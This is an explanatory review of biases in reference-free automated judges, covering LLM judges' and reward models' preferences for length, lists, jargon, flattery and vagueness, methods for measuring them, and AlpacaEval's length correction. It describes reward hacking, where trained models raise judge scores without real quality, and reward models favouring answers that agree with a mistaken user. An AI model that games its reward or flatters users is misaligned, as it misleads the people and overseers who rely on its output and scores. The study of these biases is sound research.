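# Systematic biases of reference-free automated judges and what they reward

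## What a reference-free judge is and how bias in one is detected

A reference-free judge is an automated scorer that rates a text or an image without a correct or original version to compare it with. Companies and researchers use such judges to rank chatbots, pick the best of several drafts, grade photographs that software has compressed or restored, and train language models. Their main attraction is that they cost less than human evaluators. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, put the price of one evaluation at about 75 cents for a human and 5 cents for GPT-4. But these judges are a substitute for human opinion, and many of them reward a surface feature, such as length, list formatting or smooth texture, that people value less or not at all. A model trained with such a judge learns to produce that feature.

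### Scoring with and without a reference

A reference-free judge grades an answer to a question without a reference answer to compare it with. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge on a question asking for the total price of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $280, and GPT-4 was given two wrong answers to judge, $115 and $295. It judged $295 accurate, and its explanation added $100, $90 and $90 to get $295, although it answered $280 when given the question alone. Across ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings. The number fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a reference answer.

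Newer models no longer get sums like these wrong, but a reference still helps where answers are a matter of opinion. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) had 11 open models grade both answers in each pair from 1 to 5. The answer with the higher grade matched the human choice 67.8% of the time when the models had no reference answer and 73.6% when they had one.

Photographs raise the same difficulty. Suppose a picture of a brick wall is saved as a heavily compressed file. A full-reference metric can measure how much the compressed copy differs from the original. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) uses the squared differences between pixels, and SSIM (the structural similarity index) compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch. A no-reference metric receives only the compressed copy, which does not show whether the wall was always smooth or the compression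 removed its grain.

References also have faults. At WMT, the main annual evaluation campaign for machine translation, annotators mark errors in both the human reference and the machine output. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Depending on the pair, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error.

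### How the three families produce a number

An LLM judge is a language model with written grading instructions. In the pairwise form, it reads a request and two answers and returns A, B or a tie; in the single-grade form, it reads one answer and returns a number, often from 1 to 10. The instructions already favor some qualities over others. The pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues lists "level of detail" among the things to reward but also tells the model to ignore length, and it is hard to do both. Their single-grade prompt also lists detail as a criterion but has no warning about length. Because early judges tended to choose whichever answer came first, careful users run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

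Single grades are also coarse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked for scores from 0 to 100, gave only about 20 distinct values, so two comparable answers to the same prompt tied two thirds of the time. On a separate set of matched pairs, asking for a direct choice between the two answers cut ties from 60% to 4%.

A reward model gives no verdict in words. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the request and answer into one number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard way to train one, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores s(A) and s(B), the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

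P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B)

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that one is preferred to the other is 0.5. A lead of one point raises it to 0.73, and a lead of three points to 0.95. Only the difference matters, so a score of 7 means little by itself. Training uses pairs in which a person chose one answer and rejected the other, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss, −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). This formula has no term for the person's reasons. If the chosen answers happen to contain more bullet points, scoring bullet points higher reduces the loss, whether or not anyone chose an answer because of them.

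A no-reference image metric scores a picture using only the picture itself. Some metrics, such as BRISQUE and NIQE, measure how far the picture's pixel statistics depart from those of ordinary undistorted photographs. Others, such as MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA, use a neural network trained on human ratings or captioned images.

### The judge as a hidden generator

*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) shows that a reference-free metric for translation or summarisation can itself be used to generate outputs. A translation system searches for the output that its internal scoring function rates highest for a given source sentence. A reference-free metric also rates an output using only the source sentence, so anyone can turn it into a translation system by searching for the output it rates highest. No other translation can score higher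 on that metric. This does not work with a reference-based metric, because a system does not have the reference when it translates.

Deutsch and colleagues searched for outputs that score highly on three reference-free metrics. Prism-src rates a translation by its probability under a translation model, COMET-QE is trained on human ratings of translations, and QuestEval measures whether a summary and its source document answer the same questions. High-scoring outputs were easy to find. For German to English, reranking one system's candidate translations raised the best COMET-QE score from 0.347 to 0.478. Yet reference-based metrics often rated the outputs of such searches as average or worse. In one example, a German sentence says that a man is not ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover, *Kater*, also means tomcat. Prism-src gave the correct human translation −1.6 and gave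 a better score, −0.4, to a translation in which the man has "only one powerful cat".

They then used the outputs each metric scored highest as references, and measured how closely the competing systems' outputs resembled them. A system's resemblance to these references correlated with its score from the metric at 0.95 on average for Prism-src, 0.92 for COMET-QE and 0.88 for QuestEval. In effect, each metric scored systems by their similarity to the outputs it rated highest.

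An output better than the one a judge scores highest can therefore lose points for differing from it, and a system can earn top scores by imitating it. This doesn't mean that reference-free judges rank systems badly, since a flawless judge would also score one output highest, and that output would be the best one. The size of any bias has to be measured, and it varied even among these three metrics. Prism-src and QuestEval placed most systems above the human text, while COMET-QE did so much less, probably because it was trained on human ratings. An earlier study of Prism-src by Agrawal and colleagues found no sign that likeness to the metric's own output distorted its ranking of systems. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the likeness is real even if that study detected no harm from it. Their own findings are limited because they checked quality with reference-based metrics rather than people,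 and because they assumed that human translations beat machine ones, which was safer for their 2019 data than it would be now.

### When a preference counts as a bias

A bias is a preference that departs from an agreed standard, so a judge can be called biased only once that standard has been named. Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative writing prompts and found that it tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. They did not call this a bias, since the longer answers might have been better. They then compared GPT-4 with a set of human choices, in which people also tended to prefer longer answers. GPT-4 departed from those choices when people had chosen the shorter answer, as it often still chose the longer one. By contrast, *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual answers, found that people favoured the longer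 answer slightly more than the LLM judges did.

A judge's preference for polish needs the same check. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. On a subsample of 30 pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, and two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. With so few pairs, the human figure could easily reflect an even split or a mild preference for formatting, but it is far below 97%.

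In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) test for bias without human raters. They edit an answer while trying to keep its meaning and correctness, and count any change in the judge's verdict as bias. This method is inexpensive and repeatable, but it assumes that readers would not care about the edit. One edit rewrites a plain arithmetic answer in a frustrated, melodramatic tone, which many readers would mark down.

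*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge's preferences with those of the human majority on counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. The skew is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with more of the feature. Ideally it equals people's own skew, which need not be 50%. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs on which the judge and the human majority disagree, and it should be zero. Both figures are needed. If people prefer the wordier version in 50 pairs out of 100 and the judge prefers it in exactly the other 50, the skews match but the miscalibration rate is 100%. Because the standard is human preference, this method does not count a weakness for flattery as a bias if people and the judge share it.

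### Correlation and counterfactual pairs

One way to test a judge for length bias is to pad an answer with words that add nothing and see whether its score changes. Comparing ordinary long and short answers can mislead, because the long ones may be correct more often. For example, a judge might give 10 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, regardless of length. If 80 of 100 long answers and 40 of 100 short ones are correct, the long answers average 8 and the short ones 4, so the judge appears to add four points for length. Padding a short correct answer leaves its score at 10, which shows that length has no effect.

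Correlation can hide a bias as well as create the appearance of one. Suppose a judge gives 10 points for a correct answer, none for an incorrect one, and 2 extra points for a long one. If 40% of the long answers and 60% of the short ones are correct, both groups average 6 points and the judge looks neutral. Comparing long and short answers that are equally correct would reveal the true effect of length in either case. But this works only because correctness is the only other difference between the answers and someone has labelled it, whereas natural answers differ in dozens of ways at once.

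Counterfactual pairs can isolate a judge's bias, provided the edit changes only the attribute being tested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when it changes more. The study added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then tested whether the opening letter affected a reward model's score. The true effect is presumably zero. GPT-4o was told to change only the opening, but it also corrected the typing errors. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and a plain before-and-after comparison would attribute that two-point rise to the change of opening letter. *RATE* therefore uses a second rewrite, which restored the vowel but kept the corrected spelling. It also scored −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites was zero.

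The correction is sound if the rewriter makes the same incidental changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score independently of the feature under test. Applied to leading reward models, it produced much smaller effects of length than the correlational estimate did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the correlational method. That is too strong as a general conclusion, because the instruction to the rewriter determines whether the extra words add padding or detail, and each experiment therefore measures only one way of making an answer longer. Results also vary by judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judges and none in the fourth, Skywork, and warns that an overall figure for agreement with people can hide such differences.

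Correlation is still useful for one purpose, predicting the effect of selecting among natural answers by score. The selected answers will have more of any feature that correlates with high scores, whether or not those scores are deserved.

### When the score becomes a target

The simplest such selection is best-of-n, which draws n outputs for one request and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Landesberg gives a case with four candidates of true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge would pick the 0.90 candidate, while a judge that ties all four leaves the choice to chance, with an expected quality of about 0.74. In a test on 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Selecting by those scores captured 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. Much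 of the overall agreement was about which prompts drew good answers, which does not help in choosing between answers to one prompt.

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes the model. The model in training is called the policy and is treated as a probability distribution over the outputs it might give to a request. The policy produces outputs, the judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Trainers commonly add a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another), which reduces the policy's reward as it moves away from its starting distribution. The penalty discourages bizarre text that happens to score well. It limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the movement is an improvement, so all the movement it allows can be toward longer answers.

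Reward hacking occurs when the judge's score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. Picking the highest-scoring output can cause this even without training, because drawing more outputs makes it more likely that the judge overrates the winner. Lambert describes a typical course of training in which the score keeps rising while quality, measured separately, peaks and then declines. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. A policy that has hacked its reward may score just as highly on new requests, because the score itself is flawed.

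## Answers rewritten to be longer, vaguer or more flattering

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual pairs to test how seven automated judges respond to five features of chatbot writing: length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). The table gives their examples, all answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise.

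| Feature | What the rewrite does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Uses more words | "While engaging in consistent physical activity, particularly aerobic exercises like jogging or cycling…" |
| Structure | Turns prose into a list | "1) Better heart health, 2) Stronger bones, 3) Mood elevation" |
| Jargon | Adds technical terms | "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization" |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with and praises the user | "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" |
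| Vagueness | Makes broad claims without detail | "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health" |

The features are hard to separate completely. The full-length example also mentions a recommended 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, which the short version doesn't, so a judge could prefer it for its content.

### Making the pairs

The researchers tested length, structure and jargon with 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. To test sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" To test vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language processing, because scientific questions call for specific answers. People wrote 78 of those questions.

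GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The two rewrites form the pair, and the first answer is not used again. The second rewrite is necessary because a model told to change one thing also changes others, as Reber and colleagues showed with typing errors. In another of their tests, GPT-4o reversed the sentiment of ordinary chatbot answers and then reversed it back. A reward model's scores shifted even though the sentiment was the same as at the start.

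A second rewrite cannot help when the instructions change more than one thing, as they do for vagueness. GPT-4o had to add vagueness by mentioning a wider range of topics without detail, and remove it by explaining the most relevant topic in depth at about the same length. The judge therefore chooses between a broad survey and a narrow explanation. In the study's printed example, the vague version is also a series of headed points while the specific version is continuous prose, so a judge biased toward lists would choose the vague version for its layout.

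Three people voted on each pair. For four of the features, they were crowd workers in Britain and the United States, who could also declare a tie. The vagueness questions required expert knowledge, so three of the study's authors voted on those, knowing what the experiment was meant to show. Excluding ties and split votes left between 85 and 98 pairs per feature with a clear majority.

### Skew and miscalibration on ten pairs

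For each pair i, let m(i) be 1 if the judge prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 if it prefers the other. Let h(i) record the choice of the human majority in the same way. Over N pairs:

skew = [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(N)] / N

miscalibration rate = [|m(1) − h(1)| + |m(2) − h(2)| + … + |m(N) − h(N)|] / N

Suppose a reward model scores ten invented pairs of answers that differ in jargon. In each pair, the jargon version's lead is its score minus the plain version's score.

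| Pair | Lead | Judge, m | People, h | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +1.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | +0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | +3.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | +0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | −2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge prefers jargon in six pairs, so its skew is 60%. The majority of people prefer it in three, so their skew is 30%. The judge and the majority disagree on five pairs, which makes the miscalibration rate 50%. The 30-point gap between the skews means this rate must be at least 30%. The other 20 points arise because the judge and the majority often prefer jargon in different pairs. Both measures ignore the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.1 in pair 9 counts as much as a lead of 3.0 in pair 7.

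### What people and judges chose

Four of the seven judges were open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, based on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. All four were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. The other three were LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They were told to choose the better response and given no criteria.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness the rate was above 50%, which is no better than chance. The reward models did not favour jargon overall, but they did not share people's dislike of it. They chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of the pairs, while people chose it in only 20.9%. The reward models moderately preferred length and vagueness, choosing the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the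 vague version about 61% of the time, also far more often than people did.

On structure, the miscalibration rate was only about 15%. The reward models chose the list in 89.5% of the pairs, about as often as people did, so by the human standard this was not a bias. But the low rate is weak evidence of good judgement, because a judge that always picked the list without reading either answer would disagree with people on only about 10% of the pairs.

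People chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, while LLM judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The LLM judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness.

The reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, even though the skews were close. Much of this disagreement probably reflects division among the voters. Bharadwaj and colleagues score a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so their agreement figure cannot fall below 67%. It was 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length, so all three voters agreed on only about 22% and 16% of those pairs. Random votes would be unanimous 25% of the time. No judge could match such votes closely, because another three voters would often have reached a different majority. The vagueness votes were unanimous much more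 often, on about 57% of pairs, but the voters there were the authors.

### Where the preferences come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one answer was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these modest imbalances can produce a strong skew. If a reward model's only information about two answers were that one was a list, it would fit the 65.5% by scoring the list 0.64 points higher. The lead for jargon would be 0.18 points. In ordinary use, a difference in quality can easily outweigh these leads. But the two answers in a counterfactual pair are otherwise nearly equal, so a small lead can decide almost every comparison. A skew of 90% is therefore compatible with a weak preference,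 and it does not measure how large a difference in quality that preference can outweigh.

The study also correlates the difference in each feature between the two answers in a pair with which answer was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation is −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for those of a reward model. People were therefore slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature, while the model was more likely to choose it. If one version has the feature, the other lacks it, and the order is random, a correlation of r means that the version with the feature is chosen (1 + r)/2 of the time, which is 44% for people and 68% for the model. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations and ignores their opposite signs. The averages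 also hide the fact that people and models both liked structure.

An imbalance in the training data explains the reward models' bias toward structure well and their bias toward jargon in part, but it does not explain their bias toward vagueness. The correlation between vagueness and human choice was about the same in the training pairs as in the experiment, where people mostly rejected the vague version. The reward models may have learned to favor headed lists and then scored the vague rewrites highly because they contained such lists, but the study did not test this.

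In other preference data, people do favour flattering answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that long and sycophantic answers are over-represented among the answers annotators choose. The largest recent measurement is Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 49,383 votes by members of the public in Britain and the United States on 51 chatbots. An answer that was one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 1.33 times the odds of winning, while a longer answer had no advantage. Adjusting for each chatbot's overall strength reduced the odds ratio for sycophancy to 1.12. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the more sycophantic one would win 57% of the time at the first ratio and 53% at the second.

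The smaller figure fits the roughly even split that Bharadwaj and colleagues found, since 85 pairs are too few to distinguish 53% from 50%. The larger figure matters for training because a reward model that learns from all the votes together doesn't adjust for chatbot strength. It could therefore learn a bonus for flattery more than twice as large as the one people give when the chatbots are equally strong. The exact ratios are uncertain because a language model scored the answers for sycophancy in this analysis. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when annotators' bias towards agreement produces a higher reward for agreement, and how training can then magnify the effect.

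### Repair with counter-examples

If a reward model has learned from its training pairs to favor a feature such as jargon, new pairs may teach it the opposite. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this with counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o write it into the rejected answer, and kept the chosen answer as the winner. A reward model that favors jargon will tend to score the rejected answer too high, and training on these pairs corrects the error. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and fine-tuned the reward models on them.

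The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement was uneven:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
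| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The interval excludes zero only for vagueness and jargon. On length, the models chose the shorter version more often after the repair, but often in pairs where people preferred the longer one, so agreement barely improved. Agreement may have worsened on structure and sycophancy. The reward models had not overvalued either feature before the repair, and the counter-examples pushed their preference for it below the human level. This is a natural result of the method, because the feature always appears in the losing answer and the model learns to treat it as a fault, even where people are indifferent to it or like it.

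The researchers also combined 500 counter-examples each for length, jargon and vagueness. This brought the skew on jargon down to just over 23%, close to the 20.9% for humans. The skew on length fell only to 45.2%, well above humans' 33.7%. Performance on RewardBench dropped by about 0.9%.

The repair may work less well elsewhere than these results suggest. GPT-4o wrote both the counter-examples and the test pairs from the same instructions, so the reward models could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon rather than jargon in general. The repair may also have side effects. Reber and colleagues found signs that one reward model had come to penalise complexity after its developers tried to remove several biases, including length.

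*RewardExplainer* (2026) finds features to repair by generating explanations for a reward model's choices and looking for recurring ones, so researchers don't have to list the features themselves. From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, it identified redundant elaboration and prestigious language among the likely causes of high scores. Fine-tuning against the features it found improved three reward models on two tests of bias, with little loss of general ability.

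### Sample size and newer judges

With about 90 pairs, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. Sampling error could easily explain the small difference between people and reward models on sycophancy, but the LLM judges' preference for flattery is too large for that. Every pair came from GPT-4o, and the judges are now old. The tests cover only single questions in English, although flattery may matter more in a long conversation, where a user can repeat an opinion and push back.

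The closest test of newer reward models is a benchmark by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. They started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove a feature from the preferred answer and add it to the other. The benchmark measures how many of a judge's correct choices become wrong after this rewriting. One of the reward models was the 8-billion-parameter, Llama-based Skywork model that Bharadwaj and colleagues had also tested. Across nine features, 20.6% of its correct choices became wrong, compared with 11.4% for its successor, which was trained on more and better-filtered data. For attractive formatting the figure fell from 46.8% to 20.4%, but for sycophancy it did not improve, going from 13.6% to 13.7%.

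Even the lower figures include some noise. Across the whole test, the newer model's decision changed from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right 243 times, so rewriting an answer can change a close decision in either direction.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the three LLM judges in the earlier study, lost only 8.1% of its correct choices to sycophancy. This is compatible with the earlier skew of 75% to 85%, because the answers in those pairs differed in little except flattery, while here people had noticed a difference in quality. Together, the results suggest that flattery often decides between answers of similar quality but less often makes a judge prefer a worse one.

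The preference for vagueness has less support. Zhou and colleagues tested nearly the opposite by adding numbers and complex terms to the worse answer. This change reversed 18.3% of the old Skywork model's correct choices and 7.9% of its successor's. Such a model can therefore reward apparent precision in one test and a broad survey in another. A table of attributes in *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in LLM judges, also links preferred answers with specificity rather than vagueness. The original vagueness result may depend on how GPT-4o wrote the vague versions.

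The bias towards agreeing with a mistaken user has persisted more clearly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on factual questions that each model could answer correctly on its own. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The 63% came from an older model, but a newer one from the Allen Institute for AI reached 58%. This bias is more serious than one towards friendly phrasing, because the judge scores a false answer above a true one that it would otherwise have ranked first. Several of the newer models penalised wordy answers instead of favouring them.

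Fein and colleagues also tried a repair that needs no retraining. They calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal activations on answers with and without a feature, such as length, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the length bias with little effect on general accuracy. It failed for agreement with the user, because it could not make the models less likely to endorse wrong suggestions without causing other problems, such as making them less likely to endorse correct ones.

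## Answer length in chatbot rankings and judge audits

AlpacaEval, a chatbot leaderboard judged by GPT-4 Turbo, is an early example of how much answer length can change a public ranking. Its developers built it to test Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford, and other teams then used it to compare their own models.

The test has 805 instructions typical of what people asked Alpaca's online demo. The model under test and a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction. The judge receives the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three instructions would give a win rate of 50%, the same as the baseline scores against itself.

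The developers did not correct for length, because people in the data they had analysed also leaned towards longer answers. Once teams began competing for a high rank, that became easy to exploit. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told models either to "Answer with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as they could without omitting necessary information. These were the win rates:

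| Model | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |

One added sentence could move GPT-4 Turbo's score within a 41-point range. Claude 2.1 normally scored below Mixtral, but scored six points above Mixtral's normal result when told to be detailed.

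### Setting the length term to zero

Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. To estimate this, they fitted a regression to the judge's past verdicts. For a tested model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, it predicts:

P(m beats b on x) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The logistic function is the one in the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns any number into a probability. The other terms are:

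| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_m − θ_b | The general difference in strength between the two models |
| Δ | The length of m's answer minus the length of b's |
| s | The standard deviation of Δ across the instructions |
| tanh | An S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, so each extra word counts for less than the one before |
| φ | How strongly length affects the verdict for this pair of models |
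| γ_x | How difficult the instruction is for the baseline |
| ψ_m − ψ_b | How much the gap between the models depends on that difficulty |

The fitting first estimates the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together. It then estimates the remaining terms for one model at a time, so adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the older scores. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero, which removes the length term because tanh(0) is zero. They then average the predictions from the other terms over the 805 instructions.

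Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with θ_m − θ_b = −0.6, and the instruction term for one request is +0.2. Its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 1. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the sum is −0.6 + 0.76 + 0.2 = 0.36, which gives a raw 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the corrected chance is 40%. If the answer had been one standard deviation shorter, the raw chance would have been 24%, and the corrected chance would still be 40%.

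On the real leaderboard, a model told to be brief counts as a separate entry with its own fitted terms, so the correction does not necessarily give all versions of a model the same score. It did bring GPT-4 Turbo's three scores much closer together, to 41.9%, 50.0% and 51.6%.

The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut every bad answer down to a few characters and leave the good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They added a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model's weakness before length. This reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

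### Agreement with human votes

Controlling for length brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those from public votes on Chatbot Arena. Across the 38 models that appeared in both, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, this is only suggestive evidence of an improvement (p = 0.07).

Models with short answers gained most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Several open models with long answers fell, including one from Snorkel that went from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues note that this fits the suspicion that developers of open models had been exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, although the pattern alone cannot prove it.

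If Arena voters had given length as much weight as the GPT-4 judge did, removing the effect of length from the judge's scores should have made the two rankings less alike. It did not, so the judge probably gave length more weight than the voters did. But a rank correlation only compares the order of the models, so it cannot show whether the correction was the right size.

### The information in a longer answer

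A longer answer may be better because it contains more. If someone asks about a drug's side effects and one chatbot lists six while another lists two, the other four take up space, and many readers would want them. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that this is the main reason why judges favour long answers. They divide an answer's quality into two parts:

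quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the judge would accept the answer regardless of its length, which depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which Hu and colleagues measure by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. Repeating a paragraph adds words but no information, because the copy is entirely predictable.

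In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo competed against its own ordinary answers and also served as the judge. Answers pasted three times in a row won less than half the time, as did long answers full of broad, unrelated details. When the prompts changed only how much the answers covered, detailed answers did best and concise ones worst. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.2%.

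These results show that extra words alone are not enough to win, but length may still have an effect of its own. An answer pasted three times is obviously faulty, and a judge could penalise the repetition heavily while still giving a small bonus for length. The experiments also support the claim that both parts matter, but they don't test whether the parts add up as the formula assumes.

If longer answers win because they contain more of what readers want, length control can score them too low. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if all answers were the same length. The correction raised the win rate of GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers from 22.9% to 41.9%. Part of that increase was undeserved if those answers left out things readers wanted.

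Hu and colleagues propose matching lengths instead. Their version of the test, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a baseline answer from the same length range. In one example, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of around 600 words over a much shorter baseline, while people chose the baseline. When the baseline was about as long as the answer, GPT-4 and the people agreed. Matching avoids the regression's assumptions, but it also stops penalising a chatbot for rambling, because the baseline is now similarly long.

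### A near-zero correlation in 21 judges

AlpacaEval's judge dates from 2023, and the largest audit of newer judges reports almost no effect of length. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges released by nine providers between April 2024 and March 2026. The judges compared 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions with expert human votes. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0103 across the judges, and was highest for GPT-4o-mini.

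A correlation of 0.01 means that the longer answer wins about 50.5% of the time. Norman and colleagues contrast their result with work from 2023 in which length and style accounted for 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts. A correlation of 0.01 accounts for 0.01% of the variance, at least 2,000 times less. Norman and colleagues conclude that people who validate judges no longer need to emphasize length bias under standard pairwise instructions, but they warn against applying the result to other instructions or tasks. However, Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing LLM judges still lists a preference for longer answers among their biases, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

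With 2,391 pairs, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, so the test should usually detect even a fairly small tendency, such as a judge choosing the longer answer 53% of the time. But a correlation of zero can still hide a bias. If the longer MT-Bench answers were better, it would mean that the judge was penalising length. Norman and colleagues give no matching figure for the human votes, so their result doesn't show whether the judges valued length more or less than people did.

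All 21 correlations are also within 0.01 of each other, which is closer than chance would suggest, and none is negative. Some similarity is expected because the judges saw the same pairs, but their verdicts were not identical, so the correlations should have differed more.

One possible explanation is the way the calculation combines the two answer orders. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Suppose a 300-word answer beats a 200-word answer both times. The answer shown first is 100 words longer and wins in the first run, then is 100 words shorter and loses in the second. If the calculation reverses the length difference along with the order, both results count as evidence of a preference for length. If it keeps the original difference of +100, the two results cancel, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would get a correlation of zero. The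 published definition includes only the length difference between A and B and the judge's verdict, so it fits either calculation.

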